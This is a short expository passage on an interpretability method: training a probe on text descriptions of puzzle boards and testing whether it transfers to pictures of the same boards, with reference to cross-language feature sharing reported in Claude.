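Researchers could train a probe on text boards to detect a box's position or its next move, then test it on pictures of the same boards. If the probe still worked, the model would probably represent both kinds of board in a similar way. Lindsey and colleagues ran a comparable test across languages and found that Claude uses many of the same features for a text and its translation, especially in the middle layers. If the probe failed on pictures, the model might represent the same board differently or might have misread it, so researchers would first have to check that the model could locate the boxes.
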